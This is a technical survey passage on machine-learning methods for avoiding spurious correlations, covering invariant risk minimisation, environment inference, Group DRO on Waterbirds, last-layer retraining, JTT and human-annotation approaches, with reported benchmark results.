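| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM thus scored within about six points of a network given images without colour, even though IRM's training did not specify that colour was irrelevant. But the researchers had built the two environments so that only colour's relation to the label changed between them.

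### When the method fails

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, doesn't always find the invariant rule, even when the full constraint would. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that it can miss natural invariances on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. This happens because IRMv1 checks only one multiplier instead of every possible classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether some non-invariant models would pass this weaker check. Large networks can also overfit the training data, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, attribute much of IRM's weak performance on such networks to this overfitting.

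The theory also requires many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all others if the training environments are sufficiently varied and number more than $d-r+d/r$. Here $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent quantities it keeps. With 100 features and a rank of 50, that means more than 52 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues needed only two in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for non-linear models such as neural networks.

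The data has to be divided well. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which features are spurious. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create differences between the subsets, but it may also change the relation that should stay stable. If every triangle in the training data is red and every circle is blue, no division helps, because colour predicts shape perfectly in every subset.

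IRM can also fail, less obviously, when a feature identifies the environment. Suppose each hospital is one environment with its own metal token on its X-rays, and a model uses the token to predict the hospital's average rate of pneumonia. No two hospitals share a token, so each value of this representation corresponds to only one average, and the model satisfies IRM's constraint. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero because its predicted rate is correct in every hospital. Only the prediction loss disfavours this model, and a model that combined the token with real signs of disease could have a lower loss than one that used the signs alone. At a new hospital, the token would be unfamiliar and give the model no basis for a prediction.

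IRM also selects stable features, which may not be the ones people consider relevant. For example, it would not discard mentions of a minority group if they predicted toxic comments in every dataset.

### Two processes behind one dataset

Many datasets include no record of the conditions under which they were collected, so several researchers have tried to infer the environments from the examples. *Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, first trains an ordinary model, which is expected to rely on the spurious feature. It then divides the training examples into groups across which this model is as unstable as possible, and applies invariant learning using these groups as the environments.

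Lin and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general. Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which they identify with the shape and colour of a digit. In the pooled data, the combinations occur with these frequencies:

| Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
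| No | No | 3.75% |

Colored MNIST produces this table. Its labels are generated from shape and match it 75% of the time in every environment. Its colours are generated from the label and match it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.85 gives the first row.

But a different process produces the same table. In this process, colour determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments, and the label determines the shape with 80% reliability in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average. The first row is still the product of 0.85 and 0.75. Shape is the invariant feature in the first process and colour in the second, so a learner can distinguish the two processes if the examples are divided by environment, but not if they are pooled.

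Lin and colleagues turned the second process into a dataset called MCOLOR, in which colour is the true feature. In its test environment, colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time, but shape agrees only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Given the environments? | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the true feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
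| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL does as well as IRM without being given the environments. It fails almost completely on MCOLOR, because its first model still relies on colour and its second stage therefore discards colour. Ordinary training keeps relying on colour, so it does well on MCOLOR and fails on Colored MNIST. Among the methods in the table that had to choose between colour and digit shape, only IRM, which was given the environments, did well on both datasets.

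Theorem 1 extends the example to any joint distribution of inputs and labels that comes from such a process. For every such distribution, a second process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the first process. The proof swaps the roles of the two features by drawing the same data in a different order: first the old spurious feature $x_s$, then the label, then the old invariant feature $x_v$.

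$$P(x_v,x_s,y)=P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)$$

In the new process, the old spurious feature comes first and helps determine the label, so it now counts as a cause. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them. More data would not help, since the two processes produce exactly the same distribution. The theorem allows a method to succeed on a particular dataset, but it implies that this success depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

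### What extra information has to satisfy

The missing information can be something quite ordinary, such as the date or place of a photograph. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, takes such an auxiliary variable $Z$ and learns how to divide the examples by it. The division tries to make the current representation look unstable, while the representation tries to remain stable under every such division. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the lowest loss with which any classifier can predict $Y$ from $X$, and $\rho(Z)$ for a division based on $Z$. The method finds the invariant features $X_v$ under two main conditions:

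- $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every division. Once the invariant features are known, $Z$ adds nothing about the label.
- For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division gives $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for a constant $C>0$. In other words, its relation to the label changes somewhere along $Z$.

Under some technical assumptions, both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the first fails, the method discards invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps spurious ones. The first condition also explains why inferring environments from the examples is risky. If the division can depend on the label, it could put all examples with label 0 in one environment and all those with label 1 in the other, which would make even the true feature look unstable. The same problem affects any method that assigns each example to an environment individually, as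 EIIL does.

Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to detect smiling and the training data linked smiling to gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition. ZIN scored the same with one other facial attribute as $Z$, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender annotations, scored 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may be partly an effect of the label because smiling raises the cheeks. Lin and colleagues' guidance rules out such variables.

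In another test, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data that excluded Africa, then had to classify it in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% when it divided the data by location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say the score for climate was lower because climate helps to predict vegetation directly, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without any extra variable, so its assumption about the first model can hold on real data.

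People therefore don't have to name the spurious feature, but they must judge how $Z$ relates to the label. They cannot check that judgement using the pooled data.

### How different the environments must be

Even a correct division may be too uniform to help. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much variation is enough in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, mostly for linear models with normally distributed data. Their inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and the rest spurious. For any candidate set of $k$ directions $V$, they define an *invariance gap*:

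$$\mathcal I_{\mathrm{gap}}(V)=\max_{e\neq e'}\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_e(Y\mid X_V)\,\|\,P_{e'}(Y\mid X_V)\big)\big]$$

Here $X_V$ is the part of the input that lies along $V$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The gap is zero if $X_V$ predicts the label in the same way in every environment. For the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the formula gives zero for shape and about 0.044 for colour. The invariant directions are identifiable by this criterion if no other set of $k$ directions has a gap of zero.

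Zhou and colleagues work out when this happens by assuming that the label affects the spurious features, as it affects colour in Colored MNIST. They use a list of numbers $\mu^{(e)}$ to describe how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in environment $e$. The *rank condition* is that the differences between these lists span all $d-k$ spurious dimensions. If it holds, the invariant directions are identifiable, apart from rare coincidences. With $m$ environments there are at most $m-1$ independent differences, so the condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, or four if colour, size and position are all spurious. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, the invariant directions can't be identified from any amount of data.

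The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments generally use 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, whereas the condition would require 17 environments. Methods can still succeed because each feature is either invariant or spurious, so they can check the features one at a time. In a photograph, snow and wolf are both mixtures of thousands of pixels, so a method does not start with a list of separate features to check.

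The number of examples needed per environment also has a threshold, which is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how far they differ in their spurious features. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every method makes a substantial error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice $n^*$, some method's error shrinks steadily as data accumulate. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the required number by a factor of four, whereas doubling the number of environments merely spreads the same total over more of them. This result assumes that the environments vary at a scale of about $\gamma$ in every spurious direction, along with some regularity conditions. In the synthetic data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 took the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, which is what guessing would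 achieve, to 100%.

The results on images support this less clearly. On Zhou and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, making the environments more different raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training also rose from 54% to 76%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on invariant learning. Ordinary training probably improved because adding an environment with a very different colour correlation weakens the correlation in the pooled data. For CelebA, the "high diversity" setting reduced the shared spurious correlation to zero, which makes the task easier for any method.

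Zhou and colleagues also argue that removing spurious correlations can be computationally intractable even with enough data. They construct a family of problems with a single invariant direction, which an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples. They show that any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard. However, the spurious part of the construction is one extra feature, and comparing its covariance with the label across environments is enough to identify it. Finding the predictive direction among the other features remains hard, but it would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

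### Can a built-in preference settle the matter?

The strongest reply to the impossibility theorem is that real learners always have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some rules over others. A well-chosen preference might be right for most real data, since nobody expects to meet every process that the theorem allows. EIIL's success on Colored MNIST and the satellite data shows that such a preference can work.

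Preferring whichever features predict the label best can favour spurious ones. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) provide relevant measurements in *FiLoRA*, which describes a way to instruct a model to focus on some features and ignore others. They sorted features into groups and tagged them as "core" or "spurious" for three tasks: guessing a film's genre from its plot and poster, and recognising emotions in two sets of recordings by actors. They computed the *mutual information* between each group and the label, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Several of the 20 most informative groups were mainly spurious. In one set of recordings, surface appearance was more informative about the label than small facial movements, although the movements have more to do with emotion.

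Chung and colleagues also compared how well core features alone and spurious features alone separated the labels. On one measure the difference was marginal, and in several cases the spurious features did equally well or better. On another, core features did better every time, but not by much. Both measures are based on how often feature groups appear in instructions that an AI model wrote, so they are indirect evidence about the images and sounds. People also had to supply the distinction being tested. Chung and colleagues themselves specified, for example, that a poster's colours and lettering are incidental to a film's genre.

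A subtler preference appears in work on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove the same kind of impossibility for graphs, then avoid it by assuming that, in every training environment, the invariant and spurious parts of a graph differ in how strongly they are associated with the label. They argue that this often holds in practice. For example, how data are collected is unlikely to change which of two parts of a molecule is more closely related to its properties.

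Chen and colleagues state that the assumption also resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. It excludes cases where the two parts are equally reliable in the pooled data because one is stronger in some environments and weaker in others. But both processes in the counterexample satisfy the assumption as written, because colour is more reliable than shape in every training environment, whether the label depends on shape (80% and 90% against 75%) or on colour (85% against 80% and 70%). Chen and colleagues' method therefore needs something else to distinguish them, and it uses an assistant model that has to be sensitive to distribution shifts. The method divides the graphs by whether the assistant's predictions are right, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the division. It improved accuracy by up to 30% on several of the 12 datasets they used, but someone still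 has to pick an assistant whose predictions depend on the spurious part.

### Disagreeing predictors and a few labels

A learner can also postpone the choice. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several predictors that all fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, then ask people which one is right. Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled examples from the target distribution. If the training data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, these examples might include a cow in the desert.

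All the predictors, or *heads*, share one network. Training pushes each head to label the source examples correctly, and at the same time pushes the heads' predictions on the target examples towards statistical independence:

$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of head $f_i$ on the source. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target. The third keeps a head's mix of predictions $p(\hat y_i)$ close to an expected mix $p(y)$, which stops the head from giving every target example the same label.

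Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information rather than reward disagreement, because a second head could give the opposite of the first head's answer on every target example while using the same features. The penalty prevents this, but it also limits the method. If the target contains red and blue triangles and circles in equal numbers, a shape head and a colour head agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. If it contains only blue triangles and red circles, the two heads always disagree. Their mutual information is then as high as if they always agreed, so the penalty does not favour them over two heads that use the same feature.

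In the second stage, a person labels the target examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. The standard set-up uses two heads and 16 labels, though a single label was sometimes enough. In tests where the spurious feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128. IRM could not have helped there, because the training data contains no exceptions to the correlation, however it is divided.

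The reverse is true of Colored MNIST, because DivDis needs at least two rules with low training loss, as Lee and colleagues point out. The shape rule is wrong on 25% of the training images and the colour rule on only 15%, so a head that follows shape has a higher loss throughout training. The two methods therefore suit different problems.

DivDis uses human information in two places. First, a person chooses the unlabelled target examples, which determines which differences between rules the training can bring out. Later, a person labels the cow in the desert as "cow", which establishes that the label depends on the animal rather than the sand. Instead of labelling target examples, a person can look at maps of the image regions each head relies on and pick the head that relies on the animal.

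Nobody has to think of sand beforehand in either case, which makes this less work than naming features or choosing alterations. But the labels can only select among the heads that training has produced. If camels also tend to appear larger than cows in the training photographs, a two-headed network might learn one rule based on sand and another based on size. Neither rule would recognise a cow by its shape, and the person's answers would only favour whichever made fewer mistakes on the chosen examples.

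## Waterbirds and the use of group labels

In DivDis, people label a few examples after training and don't have to name the misleading feature. If they already suspect that a feature is misleading, they can instead give every training example a group label, and the learner can measure its performance on each group.

The standard test for this approach is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background:

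| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it in the standard way until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of such a group wrong lowers the average by only about half a percentage point.

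### Training for the worst group

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\ell(f(x;\theta),y)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Only training requires the group labels, because the model never receives them as input. If this objective is low, the loss on any mixture of the groups is also low, because a mixture's average loss can't exceed the loss of its worst group. This bound therefore applies if waterbirds on land become common, but not if waterbirds appear in a desert.

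The training procedure gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeats three steps:

1. It measures the loss $\ell_g$ of each group on a small batch of examples.
2. It multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss, with each group counting in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. The second step multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and $e^{1.2}\approx3.32$, which gives 0.61 and 1.66. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, another update would move the weights to about 0.12 and 0.88. But the model is now learning mostly from the second group, so that group's loss should fall. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

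A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% for Group DRO. But it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fixed weights can't adjust to differences in how hard the groups are to fit.

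Group DRO has trouble with large networks because they can fit every training example perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves the worst-group objective almost nothing to improve. Under standard settings, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair and the smallest group was blond men, it reached 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

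The remedy is strong *regularisation*, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual or stopped training after one pass through the data. With the heavy penalty, the model makes some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. Under ordinary training, they fell mostly in the smallest groups, and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 21.3%. Under Group DRO, that accuracy rose to 84.6%.

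Small groups also overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

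The labels need not be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "eyeglasses". Each added attribute doubled the number of groups, from four to 64. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, so the result is weak evidence about how well labels for an unrelated feature would work.

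### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary because ordinary training already produces the right features but gives them too little weight. When they tested an ordinarily trained Waterbirds network on the same birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94% on grey, although it scored only 38.4% on the original test images.

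Their method, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), keeps all of the trained network except the last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction. It then fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. The background does not predict the class in this set, so using it does not help the new layer predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the examples from the validation set, which researchers normally use only to choose settings. They kept the whole smallest group, sampled the others down to its size, and averaged the results of ten such samples. Fitting the layer amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes.

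DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above Group DRO's 91.4%, without group labels for the training set. The comparison favours DFR a little, because Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set with half of each class on each background. If waterbirds are as common in that set as in the training set, about 140 of them are on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set would ordinarily be as skewed as the training data.

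These networks had also been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with an easy top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder bottom half that determined the label. When the top half also predicted the label perfectly, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the harder feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothes. It did not do so reliably when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than 0 and 1.

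So the last-layer features often include the useful one, but not always. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy feature can suppress a harder one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may also discard a key attribute before its last layer. They fitted the new classifier on features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining the last layer on Stylized-ImageNet also reduced texture bias only partly. The share of shape choices on conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on Stylized-ImageNet raised it to 81.4%.

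### Replacing group labels with a first model's mistakes

Labelling every training example by group takes a lot of work. In CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, somebody has to mark every demographic group that each comment mentions. Several methods therefore use a first model's errors to estimate in which examples the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) base one of these methods, *Learning from Failure* (LfF), on experiments with their own version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed this rule, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. But a network trained to recognise the colour scored almost 100% with either training set. The same correlation did harm only when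 the misleading feature was easier to learn than the correct one. In the harmful case, the network first learned the images that followed the rule, while its loss on the exceptions initially rose.

LfF trains two networks at once. The first is meant to rely on the easy feature, and its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each example's influence by $p^q$. With $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.81$ keeps 90% of its influence and one with $p=0.04$ keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network learns from the same examples with the weights

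$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the first, biased network and $\ell_D$ the loss of the second. If an image in an unusual colour has a loss of 3 in the first network and 1 in the second, its weight is 0.75. An image in the usual colour, with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, has a weight of 0.1. When 99.5% of the training images followed the colour rule, LfF raised accuracy on the unbiased test from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

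*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), is simpler. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full training set, with those examples repeated many times.

Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to see what the first model had got wrong on Waterbirds. It misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of all errors, which implies about 260 errors in total. Their figures also imply that over half the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. The first model probably missed many of these because waterbirds are less common than landbirds. Including them was useful, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed them from the list of errors. JTT therefore corrects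 for rare classes as well as misleading backgrounds.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In MultiNLI the spurious feature is the presence of words like "never", which often appear in examples labelled as contradictions, and in CivilComments it is the mention of a demographic group. The DFR figures are from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest are from Liu and colleagues.

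| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | For tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | For tuning | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | For tuning and the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | For tuning and all training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

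On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Small differences in the table mean little, because ordinary training alone has scored from 60% to 75% on Waterbirds, depending on who ran it and how they tuned it. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues found that just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO.

### Do networks learn the shortcut first?

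LfF and JTT replace group labels with the assumption that the network learns the spurious feature before the correct one, and so makes its early mistakes on examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. DFR relies on the assumption that the network eventually learns both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, note that neither assumption had a theoretical justification and examine both in a case simple enough for proofs.

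Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $1$ or $-1$. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples and which the network can use on its own. The remaining numbers are noise.

They prove that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough ($\lambda$ has to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows), the shortcut then slows the learning of the correct feature. The network already classifies nearly all examples correctly and with high confidence, so those examples barely change it, and there are too few exceptions to make up for that. After roughly as much training as it would have needed to learn the correct rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% where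 the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't.

This result supports JTT, since the first model's mistakes would be almost exactly the exceptions. It counts against DFR, because the network has barely learned the feature that a new last layer would need. This may be why retraining the last layer worked poorly on the images with cars and trucks.

For the case where exceptions stay common as $d$ grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron, but not yet a full proof. In the simulations, the network could learn the correct feature later in training without forgetting the shortcut, and different neurons came to carry the two features, as DFR needs. Because the network can go on to learn the exceptions, JTT has to stop training its first model before that happens. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on Waterbirds, where JTT worked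 well if the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse if it trained for much less or much more.

The theory doesn't explain why the easy feature should be the wrong one, since LaBonte and Muthukumar built their example that way. On MCOLOR, where colour is the correct feature, LfF did worse than ordinary training. MCOLOR also has noisy labels, so the first network's mistakes include many examples whose labels disagree with the correct feature. LfF gives these examples more weight, which pushes the second network away from that feature. Nam and colleagues compare their exceptions to mislabelled examples, which networks also learn late.

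Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rely on a related assumption and use no group labels at all. They show that the usual way of fitting a last layer favours directions in which the representation varies a lot. In suitable coordinates, the fitting penalises the layer's weights $v_k$ by

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

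where $\lambda_k$ is now the variance along direction $k$, so relying on a high-variance direction costs little. *Whitening* rescales the representation so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this preference. It improved robustness on simulated data and on standard benchmarks. The method should help when the spurious feature is the one that varies most, as Holstege and colleagues expect it often is, and could hurt when the correct feature does.

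### Group labels for choosing the model

LfF and JTT still need group labels for choosing settings, such as how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. All four of the lower scores are below those of ordinary training in the table above, although that model was tuned for worst-group accuracy.

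Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model because a model can raise it by using the spurious feature. In these experiments, it was higher with longer training and weaker regularisation, the conditions under which Group DRO also failed. Delzer and Bender raised the same problem with choosing between corrected models in their 2026 reproducibility study.

Few labels may be enough for tuning. JTT still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with half as many images. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full validation set. But someone must still know which feature to label, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

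Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly every method in this literature uses group labels for tuning, and argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. DFR uses them to train the last layer. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes another method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a small set of group labels to train a model that predicts the group of every other example, then applies Group DRO to the predicted groups. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, Spread Spurious Attribute scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, about the same as methods with full labels.

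To measure how much group labels on the validation data help, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested many methods with and without them in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Without the labels, they chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. Their own method, MARLA, gives more weight to held-out examples for which an ordinary model's predictions are uncertain. It then finds the few directions in the representation along which these examples vary most, and corrects the predictions only along those directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

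| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, labels for tuning | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% |

Without group labels, JTT loses most of its advantage over ordinary training, and on CelebA it does worse than ordinary training. The higher JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues' paper and the lower ones from new runs, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. On GRACE, a register of heart patients, JTT scored 67.2% without group labels, while ordinary training scored 93.3%. Giving extra weight to mistakes can therefore make a model much worse when nobody checks it on the right groups.

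MARLA's results suggest that better methods can work with far less group information. But Waterbirds is an easier test than it looks, even without group labels. If the validation set has the standard design, half of each class is on the wrong background, so a model that used only the background would get 50% in both classes, and almost any other model would be chosen over it. Whoever built the validation set had already used the knowledge that the background is irrelevant. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, so MARLA's 82.8% there is stronger evidence. Like JTT, MARLA assumes that the first model's difficulties identify the right examples, and Gourabathina and colleagues say that noisy labels can make this assumption fail.

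### Asking people what the data leave out

All these group labels record a feature that researchers had already picked, usually one that was easy to record. The researchers who built Waterbirds knew each background because they had pasted it in, and CelebA came with its attributes already labelled. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) looks in ordinary datasets for information that also takes no extra labelling, namely the signals that annotators unintentionally leave while they label images.

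In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked people to suggest the missing variable. In their example, a model that learns to predict heart disease from obesity may fail at a clinic for former smokers, who are often underweight but at high risk. If the data don't record smoking, nobody can use it as a group label, but a doctor who sees an underweight patient with heart disease might guess that the patient smokes.

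The annotator therefore sees both the input $x$ and the correct label $y$, and writes down a possible further reason $c$ for the label. Training then prepares the model for changes in how common the different combinations of $x$ and $c$ are:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb E_{(x,c)\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb E\big[\ell\mid x,c\big]\Big]$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all subpopulations above a certain size. The inner average pools the losses of examples with similar inputs and similar reasons. Without it, the worst subpopulation would be all the examples the model gets wrong, and optimizing for that subpopulation would teach the model nothing useful. The final model uses only $x$, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

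In the first test with crowdworkers, the training set had 4,000 handwritten digits, about 10% of them rotated and 10% partly hidden. All test images were upside down. The workers saw each digit with its label and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" in their own words. Srivastava and colleagues didn't tell them which transformations were possible. They turned the answers into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings were close together, and compared two answers per image, about 8,000 in all.

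The model trained with these answers reached 48% accuracy, compared with 43% for ordinary training and 52% for the same method with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from what people had written. But the researchers told the workers in the question that a transformation might have taken place, which gave them part of the answer.

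The second test was to predict whether a stop by New York police had led to an arrest, based on 27 possible observations by officers, such as "furtive movements". In the training data, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, and all test cases were in Brooklyn. Workers read a description of each stop and its outcome, then said what they thought had led to that outcome. Srivastava and colleagues didn't expect them to guess the location, and many wrote about racism or drug dealing instead. Accuracy in Brooklyn still rose from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the gain from using the true location.

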